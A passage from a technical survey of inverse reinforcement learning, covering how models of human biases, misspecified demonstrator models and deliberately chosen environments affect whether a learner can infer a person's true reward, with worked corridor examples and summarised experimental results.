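A learner that assumes rational choice with occasional random errors has to treat some of Alice's moves as errors. If she had wanted the café, she would have gone all the way there, and if she had wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop. A learner that models naive discounting can infer her preferences from all of her moves. Alice passed the nearer doughnut shop, so the café must be worth at least 1.43 times as much to her as a doughnut. She gave in at the second shop, so the café must be worth at most twice as much.

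Evans and colleagues also showed their learner three outings by one agent, which ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A version of the learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could account for the café visit only as noise.

The researchers gave the same three outings to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. This is too close to half to show that most people would reason as the learner did. In another experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers told 120 people that the agent knew the area, then showed them the agent choosing the café twice before taking Alice's or Beth's route. Participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both routes.

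Without this background, people more often gave other explanations, such as that Alice didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open or that she liked the second one better. The learner and the human judges agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each route. This shows that the learner reasons about the routes much as people do. It doesn't show that the learner would find a real diner's preferences, because the diners were simulated and the people in these experiments only judged them.

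### Learning the bias from examples

Evans and colleagues specified which biases their learner should consider. A learner given the wrong list can infer a badly wrong reward. If it accounts only for impatience, it might infer that a student who rushes to finish a paper overnight enjoys writing all night, when she had underestimated how long the work would take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate learning the bias from data instead.

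They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward and returning a policy. To infer a reward, the algorithm holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the predicted policy matches the demonstrator's. The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that gave positive or negative rewards. There were six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a myopic one that planned only a few steps ahead, and two that were over- or underconfident that a move would have its most likely result. Each kind also had a noisy version, which chose actions Boltzmann-rationally but with biased estimates of their value.

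Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to assume something about the planner. Both versions of their method assume a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. One version also receives the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and uses them to learn the planner. The other receives no rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

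The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. Each figure is the average of the published scores for six demonstrators.

| The learner's model of the demonstrator | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 |
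| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 87 | 86 |
| Nearly optimal planner, calculated exactly | 96 | 48 |

Over all twelve demonstrators, learning the bias earned 86% or 90%, compared with 80% for assuming Boltzmann-rationality and 67% for assuming optimality. But most of the advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy demonstrators. When demonstrators were biased but not noisy, assuming optimality did as well as learning the bias. With noisy demonstrators, learning the bias without known rewards was only one point better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. Known rewards helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom learning the bias scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

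The last row shows that an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model earned 96% on demonstrators without noise, nine points more than any of the networks, which plan only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helped less than approximate planning hurt. Better networks could reduce this loss.

The test was also lenient. An agent on these grids does nearly as well as possible if it finds the best square and stays there. A learner with the wrong model can still identify that square if the biased demonstrator eventually reaches it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the learner inferred the right rewards for the other six squares.

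When the researchers left out the initial training towards optimality, the inferred rewards earned only 3%, about what we would expect from a learner that can't tell a reward from its opposite. Yet this version predicted actions best. On grids with new walls, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, although its inferred reward earned 98%. All these accuracies are lowered by the many squares that have several equally good moves. Still, a designer who chose the most accurate predictor here would have chosen a useless reward.

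### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect choice

In the open corridor, an optimal agent behaves the same way under reward 1, where only C has value, and reward 2, where B is worth half as much as C. Suppose the demonstrator is short-sighted and considers only the next step. Under reward 2, it always moves right from A, because it can reach B's 0.5 in one step. Under reward 1, it can't reach any reward in one step, so it is indifferent and stays in A about half the time. A learner that knows the demonstrator is short-sighted can tell the two rewards apart after a few visits to A.

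A learner that assumes optimal choice infers from the same behaviour that staying in A and walking towards C are equally good, since the demonstrator is willing to do either. Walking to C is worth 9 from A, so the learner infers a reward of 0.9 for each step in A. This is almost as high as C's reward, although A's true reward is zero.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied both effects systematically in *Human irrationality*. They created eight biases, each by changing one part of how an optimal planner calculates a state's value. For example, lowering the discount factor produces short-sightedness, exaggerating the probability of good outcomes produces optimism, and exaggerating the probability of the most likely outcome produces an illusion of control.

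The eight biases were tested in 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the bias and its strength and calculated the exact probability of every reward. With enough data, every bias except a form of loss aversion had some strength at which the learner was more certain of the true reward than it was with an optimal demonstrator. This comparison uses the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. Biased behaviour can therefore be more informative than optimal behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether people's actual biases have this effect.

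In a driving task, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four rewards the driver was pursuing. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards, so its behavior revealed almost nothing about which one it was pursuing. A driver that planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward put enough weight on speed, and this removed half of the learner's initial uncertainty.

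The advantage of irrational demonstrators depends on varied behaviour. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational behaviour identifies it completely. Their first proof uses an artificial irrational planner whose behaviour in effect encodes the reward. The second needs only the ordinary errors of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

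All of this reverses when the learner has the wrong model. If it treated a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with less accurate beliefs than it had before seeing any behaviour. But the learner didn't need a perfect model. In many cases, it still did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limit on the number of steps considered.

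### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether knowing the error in the model of a person lets us put an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the person's choice probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse. If a person chooses an option half the time and the model predicts 57%, the divergence is about 0.01.

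Their first result is that when actions can take any numerical value, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's behaviour in every state and under every reward, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still be more than half the largest possible. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, an unknown θ describes which end they prefer, and the learner sees one choice, 0.9. The model infers a high θ. But when θ is almost 0, the real person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number extremely close to 0.9. The model is still accurate overall because that range is so narrow, but the right inference from seeing 0.9 is that θ is almost 0.

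Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the habit has to match the observed data exactly. Their second result excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can then never become more attractive again. If this holds for both the person and the model, the average squared error in θ is at most

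(2/c) × the divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model halves this limit.

The limit is tighter when c is larger. Suppose someone chooses between two options, θ is how much better the first one is, and the choice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, the curvature is p(1 − p). If p stays between 25% and 75% for every θ that the learner considers, c is 0.19, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error in θ to 0.33. If p can reach 99%, c is at most 0.01 and the limit rises to at least 1.4. So the guarantee is weakest for people who choose consistently, even though their choices seem to show their preferences most clearly.

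Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence that a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor assumed to be 0.90 when it is really 0.89, the bound is 3.6. This is hundreds of times larger than in the example above, so the combined guarantee is too loose to be of much use here.

Their simulations gave better results than these limits. In one set of grids, the agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth an unknown θ. Demonstrators who underestimated the risk of slipping headed for the goal even when stopping was wiser, which misled the learner about θ. Short-sighted demonstrators stopped too early. In both cases, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same was true when a simulated pilot misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly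 in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad.

### Which errors each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assumed the learner had unlimited data. They asked which demonstrators it could model incorrectly and still infer a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or exactly the same ranking of all policies.

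| The learner assumes | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

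The difference between the last two columns matters in the corridor. Under reward 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 stays in B about 37 times for every 100 moves to C. Suppose a person with this reward dawdles and stays 61 times for every 100 moves. They still take the best action most often, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality gets the best policy right. But it infers from the dawdling that B is worth 0.5. After the roadblock, its agent stays in B and loses the 4.78 that the detour would have earned.

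*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for maximum causal entropy and adds that the error in the weight can vary between rewards without causing harm.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. Potential shaping shows why. Suppose the learner assumes 0.90 and the demonstrator uses 0.89. If a reward fits the behaviour, it still fits after the learner adds 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ. We can rewrite this as

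0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + 0.01Φ(s′).

The first two terms are harmless shaping for an agent with a discount factor of 0.89. The last is a real reward for entering s′. If B has a potential of 1,000, the agent gets an extra 10 for each step it spends in B, so it will stay there. The demonstrations can't rule this reward out, and a smaller mistake in the discount factor would have the same effect with a larger potential.

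Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. If the learner believes an action's two outcomes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, it can add rewards of 200 and −300 to them without changing the average it calculates. If the true probabilities are equal, these additions lower the action's actual average reward by 50.

Skalse and Abate find the result on discounting surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They note that the result concerns exact agreement. They expect the learned policies to be similar to the correct ones when the assumed discount factor is nearly right, but they left that case to later work.

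### Do the two theories conflict?

In their 2024 follow-up paper, Skalse and Abate replaced exact agreement with a STARC distance between rewards to distinguish small errors from large ones. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their theorems are compatible with Hong and colleagues' more optimistic ones because the two sets rest on different assumptions.

Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would pick out a single reward. This excludes the free choice of potential that caused the trouble with the discount factor. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede that strong log-concavity fails in a simple navigation problem, and they warn that relying on their guarantee without it could lead to catastrophic inferences.

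The two groups also measure different things. Hong and colleagues bound the squared distance between the numbers that define the two rewards. This distance can be tiny even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders, as with 0.01 and −0.01 in C. They chose this measure because a reward has to work in environments the designer doesn't know yet, some of which would magnify any disagreement between the two rewards.

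The simulations with a goal or a landing pad fit both theories because the learner knew everything about the reward except one number. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results may not hold when the designer can restrict the possible rewards this much. If only one transition has a reward, for example, a wrong discount factor no longer changes the best policy. But most restrictions don't help like this. Hong and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring for a designer who has to locate one landing pad, but much less so for one who wants to learn everything a person cares about, because many rewards will then fit equally well.

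### Assuming a limit on mistakes instead of a rule

A learner can do without a detailed model of how demonstrators choose actions if it knows roughly how well they perform. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the learner a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behavior. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit.

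Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor waits in B for five steps before moving to C, and we know that A is worth 0 and C is worth 1. If B is worth b, the demonstrator loses 4.1 × (1 − b) by waiting instead of going to C at once. If we know that the demonstrator loses at most 2, b must be at least 0.51. It also can't be above 1.34, because then leaving B would lose more than 2. An optimal demonstrator who went straight to C would have allowed any b between −9 and 1, so this imperfect one gives a tighter lower limit.

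The conclusion depends on the stated limit. If b is 0, the demonstrator loses 4.1, so a stated limit of 2 excludes the true value. A more cautious limit of 5 includes it, but allows any value from −0.22 to 1.85. Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the stated limits never exclude a correct reward. Under this assumption, each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible rewards.

Kim and colleagues proved that the learner can come close to the rewards of an optimal demonstrator if either some mixture of the imperfect demonstrators behaves almost optimally or each wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit. The second condition does not require a nearly optimal demonstrator. They also constructed data that meet the first condition but on which maximum-entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount. Maximum-entropy methods tend to give high rewards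 to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that experiments on grids and in fine-tuning a language model agree with the theory. The method does not remove the older ambiguity, since a reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies every limit.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

A person's mistaken beliefs, such as underestimates of the danger in RiskyPath, affect inference in the same way as wrong dynamics, because the learner and the person calculate with different probabilities.

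Evans and colleagues' learner infers beliefs and preferences together. In one version of Beth's walk, she takes a long route past a closed noodle shop. If she was sure the shop was open, the best explanation is that she wanted noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no information about how much she likes them. The learner keeps both possibilities, so what it infers about her liking for noodles depends on what it infers about whether she knew the shop was closed.

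A second task with a known reward can separate what a person values from what they believe. Suppose a person turns down a guaranteed reward of 1 for a gamble that gives an unknown prize half the time and otherwise nothing. If they know the odds, the prize must be worth more than 2 to them. If they think they will win 90% of the time, it only has to be worth more than 1.11. If they also turn down a guaranteed 1 for a gamble with the same odds and a prize known to be worth 1.2, they must believe their chance of winning is above 83%. The first prize might then be worth barely more than 1, if they feel sure of winning.

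Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust treat inferring preferences and beliefs as a single subject in their 2026 survey. In the framework shared by economics and machine learning, people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. An analyst who uses the true probabilities in place of those beliefs assumes that people know those probabilities.

### Real people with a known goal

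Real people have several biases at once, and researchers can't look up their true rewards, so Chan and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators.

A partial solution is to give people a goal. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places, so the researchers knew where each player should land. The players did not properly account for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that models them as expert pilots can easily infer the wrong location for the pad.

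Behavioural cloning on the ten players' combined data produced a policy that imitated them, and this policy served as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator began as a nearly optimal pilot and was gradually mixed with more of the cloned policy. As the model improved, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred reward.

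This is encouraging, but the improvement followed a single path that was built to end at the correct model. A real learner wouldn't have a copy of the person's policy to mix in. The cloned policy leaves out differences between the players, and the unknown reward was only one number. The experiment also assumes that the players were trying to land on the pad and had no other aims, such as finishing quickly.

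This is the only study of bias described here that combines human demonstrators with an independently known goal. MAGICAL's demonstrators also had set tasks, but they were the researchers themselves, and the experiments did not measure the effect of their biases. Evans and colleagues' participants judged behaviour instead of producing it. The separate studies by Shah, Chan and Kim and their colleagues used no human demonstrators with known goals.

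In large studies of ordinary behaviour, such as those of Google Maps routes and Danish car owners, researchers have no known goal to check the inferred reward against. According to Rawat and Rust, the Danish study found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise more revenue, reduce emissions and make most citizens better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, researchers could check the predictions about revenue and emissions, but the claim that people were better off would still depend on the model of how they choose.

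## Can demonstrations in several chosen environments settle what one leaves open?

The changed environments discussed so far test a reward that a learner has already inferred. A designer can also change the environment earlier, while the demonstrator is still available, and learn from how the behaviour changes.

In the open corridor, an optimal demonstrator who walks to C shows only that B's reward, b, is between −9 and 1, given that A's reward is 0 and C's is 1. If the designer blocks the way from B to C and leaves a detour of n steps, the detour is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ and staying in B is worth 10b. A demonstrator who takes a seven-step detour but refuses an eight-step one shows that b is between 0.48 and 0.53.

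Roadblocks of this kind can't show whether B is neutral or unpleasant, because the demonstrator takes every detour, however long, if b is 0 or less. To test this, the designer could build a three-step bypass from A to C that avoids B. The bypass is worth 8.1 and the way through B is worth 9 + b, so a demonstrator who takes the bypass must value B at −0.9 or less.

### Ambiguity that an experiment can remove

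Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a learner can find out by choosing environments in this way. Their demonstrator always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state it reaches. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if both lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment with those states.

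Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, gives an equivalent reward. Amin and Singh call the resulting ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. They remove it by rescaling every reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when their rescaled versions match.

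All other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that some further environment would remove it. The ambiguity between rewards 1 and 2 in the corridor is an example. Potential shaping isn't a separate kind of ambiguity here, because a shaped reward that depends only on the state goes undetected only under particular dynamics.

A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, so no series of experiments can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right answer only if the true reward varies between states.

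### Measuring four rooms by halving

A learner that fully controls the dynamics can measure every state's reward using only a few environments. Suppose four rooms, W, X, Y and Z, give rewards of 2, 5, 8 and 12 per step. The learner doesn't know these numbers but sees the demonstrator's complete policy in each environment.

In the first environment, the demonstrator can stay where it is or switch rooms, but only between W and X or between Y and Z. It settles in X rather than W, and in Z rather than Y. In the second environment, it can switch only between X and Z or between W and Y. It prefers Z to X and Y to W, so Z is the best room and W is the worst.

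The remaining environments compare X and Y with gambles. In each room, the demonstrator can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to Z or W. With even odds, the gamble is worth 7 per step on average. The demonstrator takes it in X and refuses it in Y, so on the rescaled range from 0 to 1, X is below 0.5 and Y is above it. In the next environment, the gamble in X has a 25% chance of Z and is worth 4.5, while the gamble in Y has a 75% chance and is worth 9.5. The demonstrator stays in X and gambles in Y, which puts X between 0.25 and 0.5 and Y between 0.5 and 0.75.

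Each environment halves both ranges. After six environments, the midpoints are within 0.008 of the true values, 0.3 and 0.6. The whole procedure takes eight environments. With a million rooms it would take about 26, because the learner can test all the rooms at once and the number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of rooms. Amin and Singh proved that O(log(d/ε)) environments are enough to determine the rewards of d states to within ε.

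Each option in these environments gives a constant reward per step once the agent has settled, so the demonstrator would make the same choices with any discount factor. Even a learner with the wrong discount factor would therefore get the right answer.

Mistakes by the demonstrator cause larger errors. If the demonstrator wrongly refuses the even gamble in X, the learner then searches only between 0.5 and 1 and estimates 0.51 instead of 0.3. Repeating each environment would correct occasional mistakes but not a consistent dislike of risk, which would lead the demonstrator to refuse many gambles it should take and make X and Y look better than they are.

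### A limited choice of mazes

Few designers can freely change an environment's dynamics, so Amin and Singh also studied a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm keeps track of all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far. It then picks the environment in which even the least informative response from the demonstrator would exclude the largest share of these rewards.

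This greedy choice looks only one step ahead, but it works reasonably well because experiments have diminishing returns. A given experiment never excludes more rewards later in the series than it would have earlier. The greedy algorithm needs at most 46 environments to match what the best strategy can guarantee with ten, to within 1% of the total volume.

The test used 10 × 10 grids in which the learner could build walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth nothing. The learner had to find the six valuable cells and discover that one was worth ten times as much as each of the others. The researchers measured the largest error in any cell.

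With a single maze, the error was always above 5 across 100 random mazes and a range of settings for Ng and Russell's selection rule. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy algorithm, it was 0.27. With 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best, which the greedy algorithm had matched after 16. The random series also seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided no further information. The greedy algorithm was approximate here, since it considered only ten randomly drawn mazes in each round and estimated the share of excluded rewards from a sample of 1,000.

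### When two environments are enough

Far fewer environments may be enough if the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, because how often it chooses each action provides more information than which action is best. Villin and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues, and later Rolland and colleagues (2022), showed that as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant.

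In one environment, this demonstrator leaves only the potential of each state unknown. If the reward for each state and action stays the same while the dynamics change, a wrong reward can escape notice in both environments only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping in both. There must then be potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that, for every state and action,

γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s),

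where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state under the two sets of dynamics. Setting both potentials to the same constant always works. If nothing else does, only a constant remains unknown. On a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, these are 100 equations for 50 unknown potentials, so dynamics that differ in enough places will usually leave no other solution.

Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor can start in any cell and can stay, move left or move right. Staying works the same way in both environments, so Φ₁ and Φ₂ must be equal. If a roadblock makes the move right from B end in B instead of C, then B and C must have the same potential. A's potential can still take any value, because the roadblock changed no move that leads to A. If the designer also blocks the move left from B, then A and B must have the same potential too, and only a constant is left undetermined. In a corridor or maze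 like this, each altered move links the cell where it used to end with the cell where it ends now. Two environments are enough if these links connect all the cells.

A second environment also lets the designer test the model of the demonstrator. In a single environment, a good fit is no evidence for the model. On the 5 × 5 grid, however, two policies contain 150 independent numbers and a reward has only 100, so most pairs of policies fit no shared reward. If a person's behaviour in two mazes fits no shared reward, something in the model is wrong. A good fit still can't rule out a perverse planner with the opposite reward.

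### Choosing the environment where the estimate may fail

These results show when a set of environments is sufficient, but not which environment to try next when each demonstration takes up an expert's time. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing the environment where the current estimate is likely to do worst. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward. For each environment, it uses these probabilities to find the policy with the lowest expected regret. The expert then demonstrates the task in the environment where this minimum is largest.

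Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to rewards 1 and 2. In the open corridor, the same policy is best under both, so expected regret is 0 and another demonstration there would not help. With an eight-step detour, an agent in B should take the detour. Its regret is then 0.22 if reward 2 is true and 0 if reward 1 is, or 0.11 on average. With a 14-step detour, the average regret is 1.23 for taking it and 1.27 for staying in B. Taking it is only slightly better, and no other detour length gives the better option a higher expected regret. The learner therefore selects the 14-step detour for the next demonstration. The demonstrator will take it under reward 1 but not under reward 2.

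This rule does not count uncertainty that doesn't affect performance. If the expected regret falls to zero in every available environment, optimizing the average of the candidate rewards gives an optimal policy in each environment, even if many candidates remain.

The researchers first tried the rule in a small maze with three goal squares worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could place obstacles but couldn't move the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. When the maze never changed, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner couldn't find the other two. Random obstacles didn't reveal all the goals either, and they sometimes blocked the way to every goal. When the learner chose the obstacles, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes. These results illustrate single runs rather than averages.

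### Robots with altered bodies

For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined their rule with AIRL. They used one reward function, g, for all the environments, which depends only on the state, and a separate function, h, for each environment to account for the values of states there. Computing an exact set of candidate rewards is infeasible in these tasks, so they ran ordinary AIRL separately on each environment's demonstrations and used the resulting rewards as candidates.

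The tasks were a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, with different walls in the maze and different gravity or body features for the robots. The multi-environment methods learned from 50 demonstrations, spread over ten environments for the maze and five for each robot. Ordinary AIRL and behavioural cloning learned from 50 in the original environment. The researchers then trained a new policy on each learned reward in every test environment. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

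| Task | AIRL, chosen environments | AIRL, random environments | AIRL, one environment | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half Cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several chosen environments worked better than learning from a single one on every task. There is weaker evidence that choosing the environments is better than drawing them at random. Random environments did slightly better on Hopper and Half Cheetah, while chosen ones led by 18 points in the maze and 16 on Swimmer, with standard errors of up to 12. Behavioural cloning's score on Swimmer suggests that the altered bodies and gravity hardly changed what a good swimmer has to do, so that task is a weak test of transfer.

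In the maze, more demonstrations in the original environment didn't significantly improve ordinary AIRL. With chosen environments, AIRL's score on the demonstration set rose to about 65 after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off. A lack of variety in the environments, rather than a lack of data, was therefore holding ordinary AIRL back. Even with chosen environments, AIRL scored well below the expert, and the researchers found its inference unstable.

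### Choosing the environment that reveals most

Villin and colleagues choose environments by information gain. An environment provides information about some aspect of the reward if a small change in that aspect would noticeably change the demonstrator's behaviour there. No environment provides information about potential shaping, because shaping does not change the demonstrator's behaviour. Information gain is high when behaviour in an environment depends strongly on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. A learned reward is also most likely to fail in such an environment, because its remaining errors affect behaviour more there. The researchers proved that the loss there is at most the information gain multiplied by a measure of statistical uncertainty.

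Their method starts by using the available environments in rotation, since a learner needs a rough estimate of the reward before it can calculate the gain. It then requests each demonstration in the environment with the highest estimated gain. After the first phase, the guaranteed loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate depends on how many aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. If only one environment in 100 is informative, rotating through all of them wastes 99 of every 100 demonstrations, while the active method keeps returning to the informative one.

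For an environment outside the available set, the guaranteed loss has a second part that no number of demonstrations can reduce, because some aspects of the reward matter there but don't show up in any available environment. Suppose the available corridors differ only in whether the move from B to C works. The learner can then wrongly give A a potential of 10, which adds 9 to the reward for moving left from B. If a new corridor has an obstacle between B and A, an agent trained there on the learned reward will push against the obstacle forever to collect 9 at every step. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a corridor that alters a move to A, since no choice of demonstrations from the existing corridors would reveal the error.

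### A reward that does worse than copying

To measure these effects, Villin and colleagues built sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In one kind of set, a reward learned in one environment transferred about equally well to any other. In another, which they call arbitrarily diverse, some environments were closely related and others were unlike the rest. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then recorded the largest loss they found across 1,000 new environments. The table shows this loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

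| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Highest information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Rotation first, then highest information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Highest expected regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, using ten environments instead of one made by far the biggest difference, and the choice among them hardly mattered. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, choosing environments by information gain cut the loss by about a third compared with rotating through them. The information-gain method mostly chose environments that had much in common with the others, along with the most isolated one.

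In both kinds of set, the reward learned in a single environment did worse than behavioural cloning. The usual reason for inferring a reward is that it should do better than copying, but this assumes that the reward is correct. The learner in this experiment could assign any number to each state and action, so demonstrations in a single environment left all the potentials undetermined. Under new dynamics, wrong potentials can change which actions the reward favours, whereas a copied policy repeats the behaviour it learned. In this experiment, a learned reward outperformed copying only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

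Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 mazes, each a 7 × 7 grid with three goals of unknown value. When the learner chose mazes by information gain from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that rotation reached with 100. With the initial rotation, which took up a third of the demonstrations, it caught up after about 60. The guarantees require this initial phase, but it made the results worse in these experiments. The researchers suggest that the phase may be unnecessary because choosing by information gain already leads the learner to unexplored aspects of the reward.

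They also tried choosing every environment before seeing any behaviour. This worked almost as well as step-by-step choice in the ten-environment sets but did worse than plain rotation in the mazes. A laboratory that has to build all its mazes before the first participant arrives may therefore gain nothing from the method.

### What an unsolvable maze reveals

About a third of the mazes in each set had no route to any goal, and the method often chose them. The corridor example shows why such mazes can help. If the designer seals off C, A and B are equally worthless under reward 1, so an entropy-regularised demonstrator chooses each move with equal probability. Under reward 2, it favours B. When C is accessible, the demonstrator heads towards it under both rewards, so the difference in B is harder to see. Similarly, if the demonstrator wanders through an open maze without accessible goals and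 shows no preference for any direction, the learner can infer that all the cells within reach have the same reward. It can then rule out explanations in which the demonstrator was collecting small rewards on its way to a goal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider unsolvable mazes uninformative and see it as an advantage that their rule avoids them. The sealed corridor shows why the two rules disagree. An agent that settles in B loses nothing there under either reward, so expected regret is 0 and the rule gives no reason to request a demonstration. But knowing B's reward will matter later, at a roadblock with a long detour. Information gain accounts for this because it measures what the behaviour reveals, even if no decision in the corridor depends on it.

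An unsolvable maze probably wouldn't help with a human demonstrator. A person who can't reach the goal might search the walls for a gap or give up and stand still. A learner that assumes people wander evenly around the maze would then infer that the person likes walls or the spot where they stopped.

### What the demonstrator has to know

A more general problem is that all these methods assume the demonstrator immediately acts well, or makes only random errors of a known kind, in an environment it has never seen. The more unusual the environment, the less likely a person is to do this. Suppose a person with reward 1 stays in B after a roadblock because they don't know about the eight-step detour. The learner will conclude that B is worth at least 0.48, although it is worth nothing. The designer chose the roadblock because the learner could infer so much from the person's response, so misinterpreting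 that response does more harm.

Villin and colleagues extended their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators whose behaviour is exactly right for a slightly different reward, as long as that reward is the same in every environment. The learner's loss then includes an extra term proportional to the demonstrator's own loss, which more demonstrations don't remove. The extension covers someone who is slightly more or less consistent than the learner assumes, and in that case the bound on the extra loss grows with the square of the error in the learner's assumption. It doesn't cover Alice, who reaches the café when her route avoids the second doughnut shop and eats a doughnut when it doesn't. Her lapses depend on the street plan, so her behaviour doesn't fit one slightly different reward in every environment.

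The true reward also has to stay the same when the environment changes. In simulations it does, because the experimenter writes the reward. A driver who goes fast on a dry road and slowly on an icy one may have the same goals, but the learner can represent them with a single reward only if its description of the situation includes ice or the risk of a crash. If it includes neither, the learner will treat a change in speed caused by the ice as evidence about a fixed preference for speed.

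Scale is another obstacle. The guarantees from Villin and colleagues apply to a finite list of environments with a finite number of states, and their experiments used at most 49. Their method must also calculate a separate best policy for each environment. In the AIRL version of environment design, the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and the candidate rewards have no guarantee.

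### When no further environment is available

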